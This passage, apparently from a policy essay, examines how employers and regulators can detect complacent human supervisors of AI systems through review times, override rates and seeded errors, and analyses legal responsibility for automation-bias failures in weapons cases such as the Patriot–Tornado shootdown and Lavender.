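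Average review times can also hide a lack of review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports the British regulator's findings on recruitment software, describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. He was trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. If he spent three minutes on each of 20 green candidates and two seconds on each of 80 red ones, his average would be almost 38 seconds, which looks respectable but is far from the time he spent on any of them. An employer would have to compare the times for rejected and successful candidates to notice the problem.

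Override rates are even harder to interpret. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong. A supervisor who rejects those ten and nothing else has an override rate of 1 per cent. So does a colleague who reads nothing and rejects every hundredth output to appear attentive, although he will catch only about 1 per cent of the errors. The employer can tell them apart by having someone re-examine the outputs they rejected, but this will not reveal the errors they approved. A third supervisor who rejects only five of the ten wrong outputs, and nothing else, will look as accurate as the first because all his rejections were correct.

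An override rate of zero is more informative when there are many outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. According to the paper, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But at an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that no output contains an error is 60 per cent for 50 outputs and below 1 per cent for 500. A high override rate does not prove good supervision either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a qualitative review of individual cases.

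People also notice errors without doing anything that a log would record. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts assess teaching videos that an AI system had also rated, with errors planted among the AI's ratings. The experts agreed much less with the planted errors (an average of 2.73 on the agreement scale) than with the correct ratings (3.85). Yet they revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of the cases with a planted error and 17 per cent of those without one. Judging by the revisions alone, the experts could barely tell the difference. Asking reviewers how far they agree with each output takes a few seconds and may reveal more.

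Written reasons give an inspector better evidence of what the supervisor was thinking, because someone who has not opened a file will struggle to mention anything specific in it. But the supervisor can paste the same sentence into every file or have a chatbot write the reasons. She may also sincerely give reasons she did not have at the time, as pilots did when they "remembered" cues that had not been there.

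The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to record what reviewers considered before making their final decisions. The second record prevents a bias towards agreeing with the machine. If supervisors had to give reasons only when they disagreed, disagreeing would be more work than agreeing.

Disagreement can also be harder to justify. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data-protection authority (AP), gives an example in which software infers a job applicant's leadership qualities from a cover letter and gives a score of 9. An assessor who has interviewed the applicant disagrees, but may start to doubt this judgement because it is harder to explain than a number. A duty to give reasons could therefore push reviewers towards the machine's answer. Employers can reduce this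 pressure by asking for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

Cameras can show that a driver is looking at her phone, but not that she has understood what is on the road. In the Volvo test, some drivers who had their eyes on the road still let the car hit an object. An office worker can likewise move her eyes down a page while thinking about something else.

Supervisors' own impressions are no better as evidence of engagement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. A log of their activity might well have counted as proof of engagement.

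One response is to test whether supervisors understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how they use AI in their own research, but none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. The closest is how often people intervene, but a programmer who does not understand the code may still intervene because a program failed. A lender could test an officer's understanding by occasionally asking her about an application she has just approved, for example what income the applicant declared.

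### Twenty planted mistakes

With seeded errors, the employer knows the right answer in advance, so it can count the errors a supervisor misses as well as those she catches. Suppose a lender plants 20 errors among a month's outputs and expects each supervisor to catch at least 14. If she catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of passing is the sum, for every *k* from 14 to 20, of

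C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from 20.

| Share of errors she catches | Chance of passing one test | Chance of failing two tests out of two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 61% | 15% |
| 60% | 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 6% | 89% |

The test separates good supervisors from poor ones fairly well, but luck matters a good deal for those in between. Even someone who catches 80 per cent of errors has a 42 per cent chance of failing at least one of six monthly tests, so an employer that dismissed people after a single failure would lose many good supervisors. It could investigate after one failure and act only after two in a row. It could also plant 40 errors and set the pass mark at 28. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent would then have about a 96 per cent chance of passing, and one who catches half would have less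 than a 1 per cent chance.

Relying on real errors would take much longer. At a natural error rate of 1 per cent, a supervisor would have to review about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors, and someone else would have to check all of them to identify the errors. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, she would need about 200,000 outputs, or 1,000 working days at 200 a day.

Monthly tests would probably have exposed the problem in the case of the woman who approved outputs for six months. If her catch rate had fallen from 80 to 50 per cent by the fourth month, she would have had a 94 per cent chance of failing that month's test, well before the wrong output arrived.

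The employer must also count the correct outputs she rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 errors. The result also depends heavily on which errors the employer plants. The experts in *EduPanel* detected 29 per cent of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41 per cent when it was off by three and 55 per cent when it was off by four. If they caught 55 per cent of errors, they would pass the lender's test about 13 per cent of the time, and if they caught 29 per cent, they would almost never pass. An employer that wanted everyone to pass could plant only obvious errors. A fairer test would reuse errors the system has actually made, including ones customers discovered.

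Planted errors must not harm anyone. The lender would have to use invented applicants, or make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a real one. It can tell supervisors that it plants errors without telling them where. But if the invented files look different from real ones, supervisors will learn to recognise the test and may relax the rest of the time.

Seeding also changes what it measures. If the software is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and a supervisor sees 4,000 a month, she will encounter a real error every two or three months. With 20 planted errors a month, she encounters about one every working day. Her score shows how well she checks when errors are that common, so the lender cannot assume she will check equally well once it stops planting them.

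### Keeping people in practice

This side effect may be useful while the seeding continues. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends exposing reviewers to seeded faults and to variable reliability, which helped people in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Airports already seed faults with X-ray equipment that can insert a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, then tell the screener whether she found it. This gives her practice at spotting things that almost never appear and provides a score for her managers. Wrong loan decisions are harder to seed because reasonable officers may disagree about whether they are wrong.

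People who encounter errors do not always learn to look for them. A researcher reported in The Parliament Magazine that people in an experiment did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Training helped the students tested by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with wrong instructions but not with unannounced events. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, presumably knew Autopilot better than almost anyone, yet he missed exits while testing it in 2016 because he was "immersed in emails or calls", according to an email quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

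Employers can also make a supervisor record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. She then can't simply approve the machine's answer, and the employer can track how often the two judgements differ. *EduPanel* gives this some support, since experts kept their own ratings in 79 per cent of the cases where the AI's rating was wrong, but they also kept them in 83 per cent of the cases where it was right. Deciding first may therefore make people less likely to accept a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. It also takes as long as doing the job without the machine. A lender could limit the extra time by hiding the software's answer in only one case out of 20, so someone who handles 200 outputs a day would make ten full decisions.

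Reducing the number of cases that people must review might also help, and some systems need less review than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy could unknowingly have chosen the system that needed about a third more review.

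Whether rotation helps probably depends on how quickly attention declines. If it declines within minutes, as in the 1993 experiment, moving people to other work once a month would do little. It might prevent a slower drift like our supervisor's, because a newcomer has not recently seen thousands of correct outputs. But the newcomer also knows less about the system's usual mistakes. An employer could compare seeded-error scores before and after each change of staff to see which effect is larger.

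The AI Act requires a second reviewer in one situation. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they would catch 84 per cent. The real figure may be lower because automation bias affects teams too. If a seeded test shows that the pair catches only 65 per cent, the second reviewer adds very little.

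Using another AI system as the second reviewer carries a similar risk. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard's tasks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time.

Driver-assistance systems usually respond to inattention by warning the driver and then withdrawing the feature. Tesla's recall of December 2023 added both measures, but Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training and only an optional written summary, and that users could ignore its safety features altogether. In November 2024, they judged that its effect was still unclear. Warnings alone had failed in the fatal 2016 crash, in which the driver watched a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

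### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Most studies of these remedies last minutes or hours. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, notes that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly taken place under simulated conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) instead followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised a chatbot as part of their ordinary jobs. The 159 students on their university statistics course used the chatbot to work through exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to read at least five of the students' chatbot conversations a week and comment on the chatbot's behaviour.

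Even at that modest pace, tutors called the work tedious, boring and tiring. They did not know whether their comments had any effect, and they brought the task up less and less in their weekly meetings. Our supervisor would probably have found it worse to review six months of correct outputs.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now choose conversations by features such as length, save difficult ones for later, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. They also received comments on their own feedback. The researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the chatbot's instructions, so that the chatbot explained the context more briefly and gave away less in its hints.

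Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose what they read. All but one rated their mastery, or sense of competence at the task, higher than before, and the remaining tutor's rating did not change. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. Although several enjoyed sharing conversations, all but one rated the work the same or lower afterwards for connection to other people.

The study cannot show what caused these changes, because it had only eight participants and no comparison group, and other work piled up towards the end of term. It also measured how the tutors experienced the task, not how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. The filter, one of the most popular changes, could even make supervision worse, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and a dull one may contain a serious mistake. An employer that adopts it should let supervisors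 choose only some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

The tutors expected the repetition to be more bearable if they could see their comments change the chatbot. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing connection between what supervisors do and how the system later behaves. A lender could supply this connection by telling its officers each month which of their rejections had led the provider to correct the software. This would cost little and give bored supervisors a better reason to read than reminders to be vigilant.

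### Conduct, capacity or result

A law on supervision can require three different things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

| Standard | What the deployer must prove | Typical evidence | The supervisor after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She was able to reject the output | Working controls, training, practice in stopping the system | Meets it |
| Conduct | She considered the output | Review times, reasons, answers to questions about the case | Fails it, if the records are good enough |
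| Result | Supervision catches enough errors | Seeded-error scores, audits of finished work | Unknown until somebody tests her |

Capacity is the easiest to prove, because an inspector can test it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes following an action through the whole approval process to check that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, a rejection blocks every route, and a changed action needs fresh approval. The writer's own approval queue failed this audit. An organisation can also time how long its supervisors take to stop the system in a drill. Bauer reads Article 14 of the AI Act as a capacity standard and notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach. Under those guidelines, adding a person does not remove a system from the high-risk category if that person cannot actually overturn its output.

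A complacent supervisor will pass even a good test of capacity, but a conduct standard is meant to exclude her. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the ICO's draft guidance requires the reviewer to take account of the relevant data for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and organisations should document how and when a person was involved. Requiring this for every decision suits a right that belongs to each applicant, because a good average does not help someone whose file nobody read. But most evidence of conduct is easy to produce without the conduct. For example, a supervisor who knows her employer measures review time can leave each page open for a minute without reading it.

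The records may also disappear. Bauer points out that the AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A company that deleted its logs after six months might have little evidence of how our supervisor worked in her first weeks, when she was still reading everything.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a result standard, under which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This suits brakes and drug doses, where what matters is whether the error gets through. A deployer can use seeded errors to prove that the standard is met, and a bored supervisor cannot meet it just by keeping a page open. It works badly where people dispute the right answer. Someone who tries hard can also fail it, like the 36 people overseeing the coding agent, who checked the code and still missed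 the defects. A deployer should answer for that result, but disciplining the supervisor for it would be unfair.

### Testing oversight before and after use

While the AI Act was still a proposal, the researcher in The Parliament Magazine wanted it to add randomised trials of human oversight to the existing assessments for high-risk systems. The researcher argued that if a trial showed people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

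A trial of loan software might randomly assign officers to decide with or without it, give both groups the same applications, and compare their mistakes. A third set of decisions, made by the software alone, would show whether the officers improved on it. This would be much stronger evidence than the officers' training certificates.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares empirical tests of this kind with checklists. An auditor using a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but an overseer may satisfy every item and still miss the errors. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require expertise in psychology or the design of user studies, and the results from one workplace may not hold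 in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues add that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. But if the standard is left vague, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies without compliance departments might avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test when the results are unclear.

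That compromise can miss complacency, because a checklist may give a clear result without detecting that a supervisor has stopped reading. A trial before the system goes on sale can miss it too, unless the trial lasts for months. It would make more sense for the provider to run one trial to establish that people can catch the system's errors at all, and for each deployer then to use seeded errors to find out whether its own supervisors still do. The deployer's tests would be fairly cheap, since supervisors would take them during their normal work. Regulators have time to write such tests into technical standards, because the Act's duties for systems in the listed high-risk areas do not apply until 2 December 2027.

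### A promise to pay if the work fails

Bauer uses contracts to address the problem of proof. Suppose a firm sells expert reports that an AI system drafts, and says that a competent person vouches for each one. The client cannot tell from a report whether this is true. In Bauer's model, the firm can prove it by promising to pay a large sum if the report turns out to be wrong. Only a firm with capable supervisors can afford this promise, because it will seldom have to pay.

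The payment has to exceed the client's loss, because the client cannot always prove that the work failed. If the loss is *v* and the chance of proving a failure is *θ*, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ* to compensate the client on average. For a loss of £100,000 and a 60 per cent chance of proof, that is about £167,000. The firm also needs enough capital or insurance to pay, and a court has to be willing to enforce the promise.

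It is uncertain whether courts would enforce these promises. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have refused to enforce a payment agreed for breach of contract only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer considers what would happen if courts accepted maintaining real human oversight as such an interest. He assumes they would accept it only where clients can use the promises to tell good firms from bad ones, but clients can do this only if courts enforce the promises. The model can therefore settle in either of two states. In one, courts enforce large payments and firms can prove that their oversight is real. In the other, courts award compensation only for actual loss and clients cannot tell which firms have real supervisors.

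For England, Bauer puts the tipping point between the two at an expected payment of about 1.77 times the loss. If expectations fall below this, perhaps because insurers stop covering AI, they keep falling until they reach the actual loss. In the basic model, they do not recover when insurers resume coverage. United States law does not recognise interests of this kind, so only the actual loss is recoverable there.

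Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the central premise. He chose the figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from firms' behavior. He also discloses that he runs a compliance firm. The model therefore works better as an explanation of why private penalties may fail than as a forecast.

Even if it is right, such penalties would do little about complacency before it causes harm. A firm whose supervisor stops reading pays nothing until a report is wrong and the client can prove it. With a good machine, that might take years. A regulator could fine the firm earlier without relying on contract law, but it would need evidence of what the supervisor was doing, such as failed seeded tests.

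### What monitoring costs the supervisor

Employers collect this evidence by watching people at work, and some methods are intrusive. An eye-tracking camera, for example, films a supervisor's face for her whole shift. Langer and colleagues describe the AI Act as prohibiting systems that infer emotions such as sadness in high-risk contexts but allowing those that infer physical states such as fatigue. They ask which rule would apply if the fatigue was a symptom of depression. Boredom raises a similar problem. It is more relevant to complacency than fatigue is, but it is arguably an emotion, so an employer might be allowed to detect that a supervisor is tired but not that she is bored.

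Seeded errors are less intrusive because they reveal only how she handled particular outputs. They can still make her job worse if her employer uses them mainly to threaten her. Someone who fears dismissal for a missed error has a reason to reject anything doubtful, which harms the applicants she wrongly rejects. Constant pressure to explain and speed up decisions would also conflict with the ICO's expectation that employers provide a manageable caseload.

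Supervisors may welcome the same information when it is given as feedback. One of the tutors valued the comments and wanted them more often and in real time. An employer could show seeded-error scores to the supervisor first, keep them out of pay decisions, and delete them once no longer needed. If one supervisor in a team of 30 fails repeatedly, her manager can talk to her about what has changed. If 20 fail, the workload or the screen is a more likely cause, and disciplining all 20 would not fix it.

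## Who answers for harm when the supervisor of a weapon was complacent

The crew of a missile battery may not see a real error by their system until combat, when they may have a minute to recognise it. A lender can test its loan officers with invented applications and reverse a wrong refusal, but a missile crew's failure to catch an error can kill someone. An investigator then has to decide whether anyone committed a crime. Most war crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind, which a supervisor who has stopped checking the system tends to lack.

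### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and fire interceptors at them. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, recounts that the system had misclassified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers supervising the system had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the classification but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training.

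The British inquiry placed only part of the blame on the soldiers. According to the Ministry of Defence's May 2004 summary, the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The soldiers' training had covered generic threats, but not the threats they would face in Iraq or how to spot false alarms. They also lacked the communications links that would have shown them the wider air traffic, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed.

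Automation bias describes these soldiers' mistake better than the complacency our supervisor showed, because they had an alarm in front of them and believed a missile was heading their way. Complacency may have played a part earlier, when others sent them to war without teaching them how the system could go wrong.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy warship defended by the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. Coco notes that distrust of the computer's assessment, the opposite of complacency, reportedly contributed to the decision to fire.

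Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, compares Aegis and Patriot in his book *Army of None* (2018). In his account, Aegis commanders decide before a mission which kinds of contact the system may engage and how much freedom to give it, then use the automation to carry out those decisions. The Patriot crews of 2003 were more inclined to defer to the machine's classification. The comparison supports having people make decisions in advance, but it is weak evidence that the Navy's method is safer, because the two systems face different threats and mistaken shootdowns are too rare for a useful comparison of rates.

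### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the military knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

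The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. Without records of individual approvals, outsiders cannot tell how closely analysts checked each target.

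If the officers' account is right, the problem resembled the one alleged at Cigna, where the company designed a process that left its doctors no time to read. An officer who only glanced to confirm that the target was male could catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom the system had confused with a militant. Officers who followed this process exactly would still have missed most of the system's errors.

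### What an attacker has to check

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These duties apply to attacks with any weapon, including an autonomous one.

The duty to take precautions applies most directly to complacency. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with one minute to decide is required to check less than an analyst with an afternoon.

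Suppose the woman who approved outputs for six months had been approving targets. She had time to read each page, and the page for the mistaken target showed a sign of the error. If the army relied on her to verify the target, it did not do everything feasible to verify it. But if two analysts had already confirmed the target from separate sources, approving it without reading the page might breach her orders without breaching the treaty, which does not require the last person in the process to do the checking.

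The wording does not expressly require a human to look at each target, so an army could go further and argue that a sufficiently accurate system does the verifying. But the duty is to do *everything* feasible, and reading a page already on the screen takes a few seconds. Even a very accurate system would not make that check impractical, though its accuracy might justify skipping a check that exposed soldiers to enemy fire.

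Proportionality is harder to leave to a machine because someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it does not make that judgement. If a supervisor approves the strike without reviewing it, nobody has judged whether it is proportionate unless a commander did so beforehand for the circumstances of that strike.

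A commander can sometimes decide in advance what a weapon may hit. The Phalanx gun on a warship detects and fires at incoming missiles by itself, though a person can abort the engagement. A captain who switches it on in empty sea has largely settled its possible targets. Near a civilian air route, the supervisor has much more to watch for. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but an inattentive supervisor may never notice this.

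### Knowledge and intent

Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes. To see when a supervisor could be guilty, Coco imagines an army sending an uncrewed aircraft to look for targets. The aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. In one version, the supervisor approves the aircraft's request to fire, and in the other, the aircraft begins the attack and she does not stop it.

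A prosecutor would first have to show that the supervisor directed an attack. Coco is willing to assume that she did in both versions, but the assumption is easier to accept where she gave permission than where she did nothing.

The prosecutor would then have to prove her state of mind, which under the Statute normally means proving intent and knowledge. She must mean to do what she does and be aware of the relevant circumstances, such as that a target is civilian. She must also either mean to cause the consequences or know that they will follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009 ICC judges interpreted "will follow" as requiring near certainty, so foreseeing a possible death and carrying on is not enough.

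To be guilty of attacking civilians, the supervisor in Coco's example must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Judges have sometimes inferred this intent from how indiscriminate an attack was, but she must at least have known that civilians were in the area. She thought the car was a military vehicle. Her complacency helped cause the deaths, and it is also why she lacked the knowledge and intent that the crime requires.

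A different crime covers attacks on lawful targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, as might happen if the vehicle really was military but the machine had failed to detect a crowd beside it. Prosecutors can often prove knowledge from the circumstances, but for this crime a footnote to the court's official list of elements requires the accused to have actually judged the harm excessive. A supervisor who barely looked probably made no such judgement.

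Tim McFarland, another scholar of autonomous weapons, has suggested reading "knowledge" to include wilful blindness, which means realising that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it so that one can deny knowing it. This would cover a supervisor who suspects that a target list contains civilians and avoids opening the files. The ICC had not adopted this reading when Coco wrote, and he doubts that it would always be enough, because a supervisor might still lack the intent to attack civilians. Wilful blindness does not describe our supervisor, who stopped reading because she expected the pages to be correct.

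She could also plead a mistake of fact. Under the Statute, this excuses her if the mistake means she lacked the required state of mind. An honest belief is enough even if it is unreasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. The mistake must also matter to the crime, so a supervisor who knowingly approves an attack on one civilian has no defence if the machine hits a different one.

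### Recklessness and negligence

Other courts have used a less demanding standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a serious violation to attack civilians "wilfully". The official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors the laws of war, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. But the commentary excludes someone who "acts without having his mind on the act or its consequences", which comes close to describing a complacent supervisor.

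Recklessness depends on whether the supervisor foresaw the error. Errors planted to help an employer detect complacency could also help a prosecutor show that she did. If an army tells a supervisor that she missed half the planted errors last month and she keeps approving targets without reading them, she can no longer easily claim that the risk did not occur to her. Her commander would have trouble claiming it too, which might discourage some armies from running the tests.

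A country can also make negligent conduct a crime under its own law, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove that the supervisor noticed the risk. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Weeks of approving strikes without reviewing them could meet that standard, but one missed error might not, since nearly all the pilots who received a false fire warning in a simulator acted on it.

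| Standard | What a prosecutor must prove | A supervisor who honestly assumed the target was military |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (ICC) | She knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Not guilty |
| Wilful blindness (McFarland's proposal) | She realised it was very probably civilian and avoided finding out | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | She foresaw that the target might be civilian and accepted this | Not guilty, unless she had foreseen the error |
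| Negligence | A reasonable supervisor would have noticed the risk | Possibly guilty |
| Strict liability | She approved the attack or failed to stop it | Guilty |

Coco thinks lawmakers should consider negligence or even strict liability for crimes committed with automated weapons, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. The threat of punishment might make supervisors more careful, although he acknowledges that the evidence is disputed. Jens Ohlin, an American law professor, has proposed an offence of recklessly committing an international crime, which would cover fewer of the cases that existing law misses.

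A lower standard could also make it easier to convict the most junior person involved. Coco himself points out that soldiers in a strict hierarchy may be reluctant to contradict a system that was expensive to develop, and that the stress of combat may increase automation bias. A soldier who approves targets under a quota set by her superiors has less freedom to slow down than a loan officer, who can resign. A crime of negligence would be fair to her only if a court first asked whether she had the time, information and authority to do better.

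In addition to punishment, Coco recommends training supervisors to recognise the machine's errors and designing screens that make errors easier to see. He also mentions requiring supervisors to explain why they approved a target or chose not to veto it. That requirement could work for planned strikes, but the Patriot crew could not have written an explanation in the minute they had. The Vincennes case shows that teaching supervisors to be suspicious is not enough either.

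### The commander and the state

If the supervisor is not guilty, prosecutors might consider charging her commander. Under Article 28 of the ICC Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" could cover a commander who never looked at his supervisors' approval times.

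However, the usual interpretation requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the supervisor lacked knowledge and intent because she was complacent, she committed no crime for which the commander could be responsible. Coco therefore doubts that this route would work where it is most needed.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose treating a "crime" as a prohibited act, even if whoever performed it was not culpable. A commander could then be responsible for an unlawful attack by the weapon itself. Coco sees the appeal of this but finds no support for it in court decisions or practice. The proposal also treats command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting a duty, which is disputed.

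A prosecutor might instead charge the commander for deciding to use the system. Suppose he knows that 10 per cent of the people it proposes are not fighters and that his supervisors approve everyone. If the errors are independent, the chance that 50 approved targets are all fighters is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. He can be almost certain that some civilians will be attacked, though he cannot say which. He could reply that he meant every strike to hit a fighter, and that any commander who orders 50 strikes expects some mistakes. This reply would be less convincing the more errors he tolerated. A court would have to decide whether near-certainty about the whole series proves intent in any one attack.

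States are responsible for what their armed forces do even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation. Someone claiming that a state failed to verify a target must show that its forces did not do everything feasible to verify it, whether because the supervisor was complacent, poorly trained or overworked. She need not prove what the supervisor knew. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians when its soldiers honestly mistook them for fighters, but a claim based on the duty to verify partly avoids that dispute.

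State responsibility therefore covers complacency better than criminal law does, but victims have trouble enforcing it. They usually cannot sue a foreign state over its military operations, and their own government may have no court that can hear the dispute. Iran did bring a case against the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

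### What the drafts required

These gaps are one reason many governments want new rules. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that autonomous weapons are used lawfully.

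Under the draft, states should achieve this by using the weapons within a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and be able to deactivate it in time. Under a separate clause, they should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The measures also included understandable interfaces and training in what the weapons can and cannot do.

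None of this would have required a supervisor to consider each target. The assessment of legal obligations comes closest, but a commander could make it before the mission. The clause on automation bias says only that states "should" take measures, so it would not have required any particular result. It would still have given critics grounds to ask an army what it was doing about supervisors who approve everything.

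The clause was still in the draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the group was due to finish. Delegates disagreed about the wording of this clause and a similar one on unintended bias, such as bias in data. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain and Switzerland worried that a new phrase, "as feasible", weakened both clauses. Belgium and Norway also preferred the earlier wording. The United States did not want such a qualifier either, and the chair agreed to drop it. But the United States also wanted both clauses to state that their purpose was compliance with the law of armed conflict, so the chair left them open for further discussion.

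The group adopted its report by consensus the next night. It is unclear from public accounts whether the final version kept the clause on automation bias. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting the report that it contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but did not mention automation bias. Human Rights Watch listed what was cut from the final version, including references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The list does not include automation bias, but it may be incomplete.

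The loss of traceability matters for complacency because investigators may be unable to tell whether a supervisor overlooked a warning or never received one. On a natural reading, the standard would have helped them reconstruct what a weapon did and what it showed its supervisor. During the talks, Pakistan argued that nobody could ensure accountability without traceability, while Israel objected that the standard was unclear.

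The wording on control also changed. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair presented the report, however, he spoke of "control and human judgement", the same order Türkiye's delegate had used just before adoption. Read literally, this phrase requires a human to judge but leaves open whether a technical limit, such as a boundary the weapon cannot cross, could provide the control. The word "meaningful" was also gone, and a side event listed by UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, referred in its title to the retreat from that word.

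### Whether the words add to existing law

According to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, the drafters had moved the reference to human judgement and control from the part of the text on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests the reference was meant to add to existing law, a conclusion several governments resisted.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It added that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that a list of agreed elements can bind it to the protocol's rules. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law but wants each state to choose the form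 of that control. Switzerland, by contrast, argued that some of the measures can go beyond existing law because they are worded only as what states "should" do.

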